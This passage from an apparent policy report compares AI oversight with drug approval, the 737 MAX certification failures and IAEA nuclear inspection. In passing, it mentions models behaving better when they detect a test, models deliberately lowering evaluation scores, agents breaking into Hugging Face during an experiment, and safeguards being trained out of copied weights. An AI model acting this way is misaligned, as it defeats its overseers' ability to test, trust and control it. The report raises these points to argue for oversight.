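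The Cato Institute (2024), a libertarian research group, points out that Kelsey never rejected thalidomide and that the FDA might eventually have approved it. But this understates what the delay achieved, because doctors elsewhere discovered the harm while she was asking questions. Americans were safe partly because other countries had tried the drug first, so the case is a poor model for a technology that companies release almost everywhere on the same day.

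Thalidomide still reached some Americans. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,000 doctors for what it called research, and many of the doctors kept poor records or none. The FDA linked the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States. The 1938 act strictly controlled sales but barely regulated this kind of experimental use.

### What a company has to prove

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly because he thought companies were charging high prices for new drugs that did little good. His bill was in trouble until newspapers reported the thalidomide story in July 1962. Congress then passed it unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it in October.

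The 1962 amendments required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. The two are hard to separate, since a risk of liver damage might be acceptable in a cancer treatment but not in a sleeping pill. The amendments also ended the rule that let a company start selling a drug if the FDA missed its deadline. Companies now had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a drug on people, and the agency could change or stop a trial. According to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, Kelsey later led the branch responsible for experimental drugs.

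The modern process starts with laboratory and animal tests. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose and look for obvious harm. In phase 2, they give it to up to a few hundred patients to get a first idea of whether it works. Phase 3 usually involves several hundred to several thousand patients, whom researchers randomly assign to receive either the new drug or a comparison, such as a dummy pill or the existing treatment. Ideally, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which. If the groups then fare differently, the drug is the likely reason. About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 wins approval.

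Even a good trial can miss rare dangers. If none of the *n* patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A trial of 3,000 patients therefore cannot rule out a side effect that affects 1 person in 1,000. If 10 million people later take the drug, up to 10,000 of them could suffer it.

This is why companies must keep reporting side effects after approval, and why the FDA can order further studies or withdraw a drug. The system can be slow. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and about 20 million Americans had taken it by 2004. That year its maker, Merck, withdrew it because a new trial had found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

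### The drug lag

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the 1962 law did more harm than good. Companies in the United States introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical entities (drugs based on a single compound that nobody had sold before) a year in the twelve years up to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman tried to estimate how much of this fall the law caused.

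He assumed that companies decide how many drugs to develop based on how many are already on sale and on the size of the market, which he measured by prescriptions and spending on doctors. He fitted an equation to the years 1948 to 1962 and used it to predict how many new drugs would have appeared afterwards under the old rules. The prediction was about 41 a year, so he blamed the law for the whole decline. He then estimated what patients lost by not having the missing drugs and subtracted the money they saved by not buying useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all American spending on drugs.

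One reason for doubt is that the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed. Peltzman's equation explains that fall well, but he fitted it to only fifteen years of data, and an equation can fit so few points closely and still predict badly. Defenders of the FDA argued that researchers had used up the easier discoveries, but a comparison with Britain counts against this. American companies introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain did in 1960 and 1961, but only 0.52 times as many from 1966 to 1971, although British scientists would have faced the same shortage of easy discoveries.

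His claim that the law did not screen out bad drugs is weaker. He used evaluations by the American Medical Association to count drugs that were ineffective, or no better than something cheaper. By his own deliberately harsh standard, 16 of 80 drugs from just before the law were in this group, compared with 9 of 94 afterwards. The share fell by about half, although with so few drugs this could have been chance. More importantly, his calculation left out safety, and preventing even one disaster on the scale of thalidomide would be a large benefit.

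The law probably slowed the arrival of useful drugs, but Peltzman did not show that it left patients worse off overall. His work still points to a problem with any approval system. An official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain it to Congress, while the patients who die waiting for a good one appear only in statistics, as do the people harmed by smoke from German coal plants.

Some victims of delay did protest publicly. In 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters, and the agency later began approving some drugs for serious diseases faster, based on early signs of benefit. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and the typical review time fell from more than two years to about one. *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". But the FDA still required large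 randomised trials, one of which had about 44,000 volunteers. Much of the time saved came from overlapping steps that companies usually take one after another.

### Boeing's employees and the FAA's work

The FAA approves an aircraft's design by issuing a type certificate. It then issues an airworthiness certificate for each plane the factory builds. The agency has never had enough engineers to check everything itself, so for more than fifty years it has let manufacturers' employees do some safety approvals on its behalf, a practice called delegated certification. Aviation regulators around the world use some version of it.

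Since 2005 the FAA has delegated this authority to whole companies, which choose the employees who exercise it. The agency meant to keep authority over new and safety-critical designs, but it often delegated more as a project went on. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks on the plane in 2013 and for 79 of 91 by November 2016.

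Delegation has advantages. An engineer who has worked on a wing for ten years understands it better than a visiting official can. And American airlines had only one passenger death in accidents between 2010 and 2018, while the FAA was delegating heavily. The weakness is that Boeing paid these employees and decided their promotions. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

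### How the software came to rely on one sensor

Boeing designed the MAX in a hurry because its rival Airbus was selling a more efficient version of the A320. It put larger engines on the 737, a design the FAA had first certified in 1967, instead of developing a new plane. The engines sat higher and further forward than before, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to lift the plane's nose. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

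MCAS used an angle-of-attack sensor, a small vane that measures the angle at which the wings meet the air. The plane had two, one on each side, but the software read only one at a time. Relying on one sensor mattered less in the original design, because MCAS would act only if a separate instrument also detected unusually strong forces on the plane. In March 2016 Boeing extended the system to low speeds, where those forces are absent, so engineers removed the second condition. They also let the software move the stabiliser about four times as far. One faulty vane could now cause MCAS to push the nose down hard, and to do it again each time the pilots corrected it.

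Regulators would not normally accept a design in which a single failure could destroy the aircraft. Boeing assumed that pilots would prevent this by recognising the problem and switching off the stabiliser's motors within about four seconds. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". In 2015, an employee with delegated authority asked whether one broken sensor could set off MCAS, but his colleagues did not change the design.

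### What the regulator was missing

The FAA did not know about the test pilot's ten seconds or the employee's question. At a meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff had decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing employee who was supposed to represent the FAA agreed.

Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX after a short computer course, without expensive time in a simulator. It had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off the price of each plane if regulators required simulator training. In 2016, hours after approving a more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed knew only about the less powerful version.

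Some of this was within the rules, which didn't require Boeing employees with delegated authority to report every safety concern to the FAA. The committee's staff found several cases in which they hadn't. The relevant knowledge stayed inside the company, much as the warning about Three Mile Island's relief valve had stayed in a manufacturer's files.

### The crashes

On October 28, 2018, a newly fitted vane on a Lion Air MAX gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit worked out which switches to use, and the plane landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported some of the warnings but not that the crew had used the switches. The next day, a different crew took off in the same plane and countered MCAS more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

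The FAA then estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It reminded pilots how to switch off the stabiliser and let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346. China, the European Union and others grounded the plane before the United States did.

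Boeing's defenders blamed the airlines, with some justification. Lion Air's mechanics had supplied photographs as evidence of a repair, but the photographs turned out to show a different plane. Still, both captains had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, and a well-designed aircraft should survive one broken sensor and a confused crew. Boeing and the FAA said that the MAX had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure argued, in a report written by its Democratic staff, that the rules therefore had to change, and Democrats and Republicans later accepted that point in law.

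### From the 2020 reforms to 2026

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, especially any that act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the company employees who receive delegated authority and gives them an adviser at the agency. Managers who interfere with their work face fines. Before delegating decisions about critical systems, the agency must also examine the company's assumptions about how fast pilots will react.

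The act barred the FAA, after two years, from certifying any airliner without a modern system for ranking cockpit warnings. Boeing had not finished certifying two more versions of the MAX by then, so Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing improve the sensors and warnings on the whole fleet. The FAA's certification of the second version, the MAX 10, in October 2026 triggered those requirements, according to *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026).

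The FAA had meanwhile taken back some of the routine checking. It began issuing every MAX's airworthiness certificate itself in 2019 and did the same for the 787 in 2022. It also limited how many MAX jets Boeing could build after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight in January 2024. In September 2025 the FAA and Boeing started inspecting finished planes in alternate weeks, and their inspectors reached similar findings. *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reports that Boeing got its full authority back in July 2026. Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment, though Boeing's inspectors knew the FAA was comparing the results.

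The FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August, after Boeing updated its flight-control software and redesigned a system that keeps ice off the engines. ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026) also reports that FAA inspectors will stay in Boeing's factories.

### A regulator that needs the company

Only Boeing and Airbus make large airliners in quantity, and American officials want Boeing to succeed. OPB's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026) reports that when the FAA certified the MAX 10, the transportation secretary called it "a major win for American manufacturing". Customers had ordered 1,555 of the planes. Refusing such a design outright would damage one of the country's biggest exporters, and airlines could not simply buy from Airbus, which has a backlog of several years.

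The agency also needs Boeing's engineers to explain Boeing's planes. This combination encourages regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. FAA managers sometimes overruled their own specialists in Boeing's favour, including on the lightning protection of the 787. In a 2020 survey, 56% of the FAA's aircraft certification staff thought that outside influence on the agency was affecting safety. Congress had removed the FAA's formal duty to promote aviation in 1996, so separating promotion from regulation, as Congress did for nuclear power in 1974, is not always enough to prevent capture.

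The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months, and the MAX 10 will reach airlines about four years later than Boeing once planned. The agency could hurt Boeing, but it used that power mainly after 346 people had died.

The FDA is in a better position to refuse. Hundreds of companies develop drugs, most of their candidates fail anyway, and a rejection rarely threatens the industry or takes away treatments patients already have. The FDA also has a standard test, the randomised trial. Drug companies also check their own products, in the sense that they run and pay for the trials, but they have to submit the plan beforehand and the detailed results afterwards. A bad outcome in a randomised trial is harder to hide than an engineer's mistaken assumption about pilots.

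Drug regulators can also be too lenient. In 2021 the FDA approved Aduhelm, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, although almost none of its outside advisers thought the evidence showed that it worked. Three of the advisers resigned, and the drug's maker discontinued it in 2024.

An American AI regulator would start out closer to the FAA's position than to the FDA's. It would oversee a few firms that the government regards as national assets, and those firms employ most of the people who understand frontier models. The White House accord already asks each company to have an internal team check its safety controls. This resembles delegated certification, except that no regulator has set the standards the team applies. The MAX case suggests an easy protection, which is to require such teams to report serious concerns to an outside authority even when their managers consider the matter closed.

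### What would count as a trial of an AI model?

A drug trial tests whether one substance, at a set dose, helps people with one condition. A frontier model has no fixed purpose or pattern of use, which is why Khlaaf doubted that anyone could prove one safe for every use.

Researchers can run a proper trial on some narrow questions, such as whether a model would help amateurs make a dangerous virus. They could recruit volunteers and give them harmless laboratory tasks that need the same skills. A randomly chosen half would have the model, and the rest would have only internet searches. If the group with the model did much better, the model would be a danger. But such a trial takes weeks or months and answers one question about one model.

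Other tests are much faster, since a developer can run a model through hundreds of thousands of tasks in a day. But the arithmetic of rare side effects still applies. If a model completes 300,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100,000. If customers give it a billion tasks a day, it could fail dangerously 10,000 times a day. This also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which is doubtful when people keep finding new uses for the product.

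AI companies also retrain their models, give them new tools and alter their instructions every few weeks, whereas a drug's molecule is the same ten years after approval. Requiring a new trial for every change would make it hard to fix known faults, but if no change needed one, approval would soon mean little. The FDA has some experience with this problem, having approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models. The agency lets some makers agree in advance on which changes they can make without new approval. That works for software with a single job, such as spotting tumours on scans, because the maker can repeat the same test after each update.

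The MAX shows how a company might exploit such a rule. It was the twelfth variation on the original 737, so Boeing needed only an amended certificate, and its staff had good commercial reasons to make MCAS sound like a minor addition. An AI company would have the same incentive to call a much more capable model an update. A regulator could guard against this by retesting a model whenever its measured abilities rise by a certain amount, whatever the company calls it.

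The last difficulty, that a model may behave better when it detects a test, has no equivalent in medicine. Car regulators had a similar problem with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. The company sold about 11 million such cars before researchers exposed this by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Regulators could study how AI models behave in real use, with protection for customers' privacy, and make tests hard to distinguish from everyday work. This would be harder than catching Volkswagen, however, because an AI model may work out that researchers are studying it, which the cars' software could not do.

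### Harm before the sale

When Merrell's doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women in the United States, they exposed the women's children to a drug that nobody could legally sell there. The equivalent for AI is a company's use of a model before release. Employees may let the model write the company's code, run experiments and help to train its successor, often with fewer restrictions than a customer would face. A rule that applied only to products on sale would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face, because they did so during an experiment.

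Some proposals leave this gap on purpose. Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center (2026) published a plan for a federal AI agency that would regulate "the deployment, but not the development" of AI. Systems with little impact would only need to be transparent, more important ones would need audits and human oversight, and an expert board would review the most important before deployment. Exempting development protects research, and it made sense when unreleased models could do little more than answer questions, but it makes less sense for unreleased agents that can act on other people's computers.

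The part of drug law most worth copying may therefore be the control of trials that Congress added in 1962. A developer would submit a plan before using a powerful new model, even internally. The developer could first test the model cut off from the internet, then let a few employees use it under close monitoring, and widen access only as evidence accumulated. A regulator could stop the process at any stage. In medicine, this limits the harm even when nobody can predict what a drug will do, because a few dozen people take it before a few thousand do. The comparison is imperfect because a single escaped copy of a model might do more harm than a drug that makes one volunteer sick. But releasing a new system gradually is still better than releasing it all at once.

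### An FDA for AI

The idea of drug-style approval for AI has been around for years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, suggested something like the FDA for AI to Congress in 2023. *Certified Safe* argued for it in 2024, but listed steps that governments should take first, some of them urgently. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, President Trump's economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which companies would release models only once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

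Critics objected within days. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, predicted little gain in security and a lot of harm to innovation and competition. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argued that official approval had held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. The order Trump signed in early June made testing voluntary and stated that it should not be read as a licensing system. OpenAI's plan for a federal framework, published the same week, included an evaluator that could not block a release, as the Institute for Security + Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out.

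*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* presents the strongest version of the drug-lag argument. Delaying one medicine hurts patients with one disease, but delaying a frontier model could hold back medical research, computer security and much of the economy at once. That harm would be serious, but AI users could keep using the previous model during a review, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease has nothing to take while the FDA deliberates. If each review took three months, customers would always have models about three months behind the best ones. The gap would not keep growing unless the reviews also slowed research.

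The same essay argues that approval favours large companies, which can afford lawyers and withstand long waits. This has happened to some extent with medicines, where small firms often sell their discoveries to big ones before the final trials. But a rule that applied only to the most capable models would affect few start-ups, because hardly any can afford to train one.

Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) prefers voluntary testing with CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, and praises the US government for collaborating with companies while the European Union treats them as adversaries. Companies may well share more with an agency they don't fear. But the FAA also collaborated with industry, and in 2017, four months after approving the MAX, it reorganised its certification office partly to strengthen those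 partnerships.

The Cato Institute (2026) raises the hardest objection to answer, that officials could use an approval process to punish companies the government dislikes. The danger is greater with AI than with medicines because models also produce speech. The FDA is open to political pressure too, but a company usually knows in advance what its trial has to show, and can point to the results if the agency rejects its drug. Frontier AI has no agreed test of this kind yet, so each refusal would depend heavily on officials' judgment, and a company that was out of favour would struggle to prove that it was refused because of its politics and not its model.

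## International inspection of nuclear material

The FDA can keep a drug out of American pharmacies, but it cannot stop a foreign company from selling it elsewhere. This rarely matters to Americans, because a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it. A foreign atomic bomb threatens everyone within its reach, so within a year of Hiroshima governments began trying to control nuclear material across borders.

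### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy. Under the plan, an international authority would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had helped write an earlier version, doubted that inspectors could reliably police such plants if each country ran its own. Baruch added punishments for cheating, which no great power could veto.

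The plan failed mainly over who would go first. The United States would give up its bombs only after the authority was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and abandon its own bomb project while the Americans were still armed. The Soviets proposed instead that countries ban and destroy atomic weapons first and arrange inspection afterwards. Neither side trusted the other enough to accept its proposal. The United States tested two more bombs in the Pacific that July. In December the commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet cooperation.

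Backovsky and Bryson point out in *Going Nuclear?* that the United States produced almost half the world's economic output at the time. Even with that much power, it could not get an agreement that left its main rival at a disadvantage.

### Help in return for inspection

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest bargain in 1953, called Atoms for Peace. Countries would get help with reactors, nuclear medicine and training, and in return would let inspectors check that they were not using the help to make weapons. Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable and draw the public's attention away from its military side. According to RSIS's *Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2023), 81 nations approved the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and the agency opened the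 following July.

At first the International Atomic Energy Agency had little to inspect, because it could check only the items that a country had agreed to put under its supervision. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a Canadian-supplied reactor that the agency had no right to inspect.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 went much further. Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. In exchange, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had already tested bombs promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote much of the treaty together during the Cold War because neither wanted a dozen more countries to have the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

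### How inspectors keep the account

The IAEA calls its measurements and inspections "safeguards", and the method resembles a financial audit. A country first gives the agency the design of each nuclear plant and a list of the material in it, then reports all material that enters or leaves.

Inspectors visit to compare the records with the material on site. They count fuel rods, weigh containers and use radiation detectors to check that a container's contents match its label. They also send small samples to the agency's laboratory near Vienna. Between visits they rely on seals and cameras. One kind of metal seal has a random pattern of scratches on the inside, which inspectors photograph beforehand so they can recognise a forgery. Cameras in tamper-evident boxes regularly photograph places such as the pools where plants store used fuel.

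Inspectors cannot trace every gram, so the agency defines a "significant quantity" of each material. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* quotes the agency's definition, which is roughly the amount for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For uranium, only uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction, counts toward these quantities. The agency also has a target for how soon its inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing.

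| Material | Significant quantity | Target time for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 month |
| Plutonium still inside used fuel | 8 kg | 3 months |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 month |
| Uranium below 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 1 year |

The quantities allow for waste during manufacture. Even so, 8 kg of plutonium is high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg and later designs could use less. The deadlines are also debatable. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's principle that inspectors should notice a loss in about the time a country would need to turn the material into a weapon, assuming it had secretly prepared everything else. The agency estimates that a country could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in seven to ten days, so a monthly check might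 come too late.

Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 400 kg and ships out 380 kg. It should have 100 + 400 − 380 = 120 kg left. Inspectors measure 118 kg, so 2 kg is unaccounted for. This could be theft, plutonium dust stuck in the pipes, or a measurement error.

If the typical measurement error over the year is 0.5% of the 400 kg that came in, or 2 kg, a gap of this size is unremarkable. Inspectors might investigate any gap above 3.3 kg, which a plant with no theft would exceed by chance about one year in twenty. They would then have a 95% chance of noticing a theft of 6.6 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. But in a plant ten times as large, with equally accurate measurements, the typical error would be 20 kg. A thief would have to take 66 kg, enough for eight bombs, for inspectors to have the same chance of noticing from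 the account alone.

By 1994, about 70 kg of plutonium had collected inside the equipment of a fuel plant at Tokai in Japan. Nobody had stolen it, but inspectors could not prove that from the accounting records alone, which is why the International Atomic Energy Agency also needs seals and cameras.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors visited its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year. They found all the material that Iraq had declared. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country, and they discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. In June they photographed some of the equipment leaving a military base on lorries while Iraqi guards fired into the air. Part of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings the inspectors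 had never entered.

Iraq had also planned to use the declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it started a crash project to take the bomb-grade fuel from its research reactors, hoping to build a weapon before the agency found out.

The IAEA responded with stronger rules, published in 1997 as the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts them must also declare its uranium mines, its nuclear research and its manufacture of key equipment. Inspectors can ask to visit undeclared places, sometimes with only 24 hours' notice, and can swab surfaces to check for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. The protocol is voluntary. The agency counts 136 states that have it in force, a little over two-thirds of those with safeguards agreements. It also says its funding has not kept up with the demand for inspections.

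Better detection did not give the agency power to make a country obey. In 1992 its laboratory found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea restricted the inspectors' access, left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Powerful countries can also ignore the agency when it finds no evidence of a violation. In 2003 its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded despite this report, which turned out to be right.

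### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman of OpenAI cited the IAEA as a precedent when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. That month he and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for any AI project above a certain level of capability or compute. The authority would inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. Each country would still decide matters such as what a chatbot may say.

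Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested three institutions: a joint international laboratory for the most advanced research, an agency like the IAEA to watch for unsafe projects elsewhere, and a body in which many countries decide how to use the results. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, endorsed the idea of an AI watchdog in June 2023 but gave much less detail.

Others care more about the assistance side of the 1957 bargain. RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, published a proposal for an agency that would align countries' AI rules, share safety information and train people in poorer countries. Backovsky and Bryson want both inspection and technical help, with a permanent staff that member governments cannot easily pressure.

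Bryson had seen the alternative while serving as an expert for the Global Partnership on AI, which 15 members founded in 2020. The first Trump administration had insisted on terms that kept the partnership from developing high-level AI policy or working on defence. Backovsky and Bryson write that its experts had to invent their own projects in their spare time and had little contact with the governments they were supposed to advise.

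These proposals differ enough that a government could support "an IAEA for AI" without agreeing to let anyone inspect its companies. The IAEA could combine help with inspection because countries without reactors wanted the help. OpenAI's leaders said much more about inspection than about what a country would get for accepting it.

An AI agency would also have to inspect different countries, because nuclear safeguards fall mainly on those without nuclear weapons. In the five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, the International Atomic Energy Agency's conclusions for 2024 covered only "selected facilities", according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. Those two countries have the best AI models, so an AI agency that exempted them would be nearly pointless.

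Inspection between rivals has better precedents. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament project, notes that Argentina and Brazil both once had secret nuclear programmes and now inspect each other through a joint agency. In both cases, each side had to accept the same intrusion it demanded from the other.

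### Is there a line to inspect?

Critics of the idea say that AI has no clear boundary between peaceful and dangerous uses. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out that a country can run nuclear power plants without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors can treat either step as a warning. An AI system that helps chemists find new medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent, and inspectors could not tell from the system which of them was using it.

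AI is also useful to far more people than nuclear power is. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) notes that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has uses in almost every industry. Restrictions on AI would therefore cost more and meet more resistance.

Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, replies that the nuclear line was never as clear as it now looks. Governments negotiated it, and most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been arguments about where it lies. The physics supports her. Fuel for a typical power reactor contains about 4% uranium-235, compared with about 90% in a bomb, but producing that fuel takes roughly 70% of the enrichment work needed to reach bomb grade. This is why governments spent years arguing with Iran over how much uranium it could enrich, and to what level,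 for a programme it described as peaceful.

Governments can set a useful threshold even where no natural one exists. Nuclear negotiators could define theirs as an enrichment percentage, which instruments can measure. But AI negotiators would have to use test scores, which a model might deliberately lower, or the amount of compute used in training, which is only a rough guide to danger.

### Counting chips

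AI models are also much easier to move than nuclear equipment. Klyman and Piliero observe that spies would probably notice one country shipping reactors and centrifuges to another. But no agency could account for every copy of a model's weights, and anyone who obtains a copy can cheaply remove the model's protections with further training.

The usual reply is that inspectors should count chips. AI Frontiers opposes the idea but reports that a few companies dominate the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI. Klyman and Piliero add that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

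Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because inspectors can count them exactly, while some plutonium turns to dust and sticks to the pipes of the plant that processes it. If a data center starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000, it should have 115,000 at the end, and an inspector can confirm this by checking serial numbers.

But plutonium is dangerous wherever it is, whereas the danger of a chip depends on what somebody runs on it. After counting the chips, an inspector would still need to know whether their owner had used them to forecast the weather or to train a model to break into computers. A more recent article in AI Frontiers proposes that the United States and China give auditors comprehensive access to their major AI companies. This could work technically, but each government would worry that the other's auditors were spies,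 as the Soviet Union worried about inspectors in 1946.

Developers can also use chips without possessing them, which is impossible with plutonium. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data center in another country, and the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on this in November 2026. Some chips escape the system altogether, since smugglers have brought large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips into China.

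The supply may not stay concentrated either. AI Frontiers expects Chinese companies to catch up eventually, especially since export controls give them a reason to try. The 1957 bargain had a similar weakness, because countries that could build their own reactors needed the agency's help less.

### When the significant quantity keeps shrinking

A significant quantity of plutonium is about the same today as in the 1970s, but the amount of computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling because developers find better methods. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that this amount halved about every eight months. At that rate, if an agency began by monitoring every group of 100,000 chips or more, then after four years, or six halvings, developers could train an equally capable model with about 100,000 / 64 ≈ 1,600 chips of the same kind. The agency would have to lower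 its threshold repeatedly, and would soon be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses.

This is probably the strongest technical objection to copying the IAEA. But better methods also help the largest data centers, so the most capable new models would probably still come from there. Inspectors who watched only those sites could see new dangers first, giving governments some time to prepare before smaller groups caught up. The critics in AI Frontiers accept that export controls can give governments time in this way, and ask how they would use it.

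AI Frontiers also argues that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while a slightly better AI model brings only a slight advantage. This seems right for most of today's uses, but it also partly supports the case for inspection, because if a small amount of cheating brings only a small advantage, inspectors can be less exact than they are with plutonium. That would change if AI began to improve itself so quickly that a short lead became permanent, and AI Frontiers admits that superintelligence might have such an effect.

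### Agreement without a Hiroshima

Many critics doubt that governments will agree to such intrusive inspections before a disaster. Klyman and Piliero note that AI has not yet caused mass deaths, whereas everyone involved in nuclear diplomacy knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Röhrlich considers this account of nuclear history too simple. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and despite the shock of 1945, the Baruch Plan failed a year later. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed eleven years after that. The treaty depended less on shared horror than on the two superpowers' common interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. The United States and China may have a similar interest in keeping the most dangerous AI away from terrorists and criminals.

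Many critics would rather start with something easier than inspection. AI Frontiers recommends standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements that limit behaviour instead of technology. In 1972, for example, the American and Soviet navies agreed to warn each other about dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Klyman and Piliero suggest a similar duty to give notice of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs.

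### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

The United States and China have taken a step in that direction. On September 20, 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks did not cover export controls on chips, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

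The White House released a list of outcomes that included a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the list did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House also announced that the United States and China had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it AI throughout.

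In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing methods would be useful even without inspection, because two governments that test for the same dangers can discuss the results.

When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hold back innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

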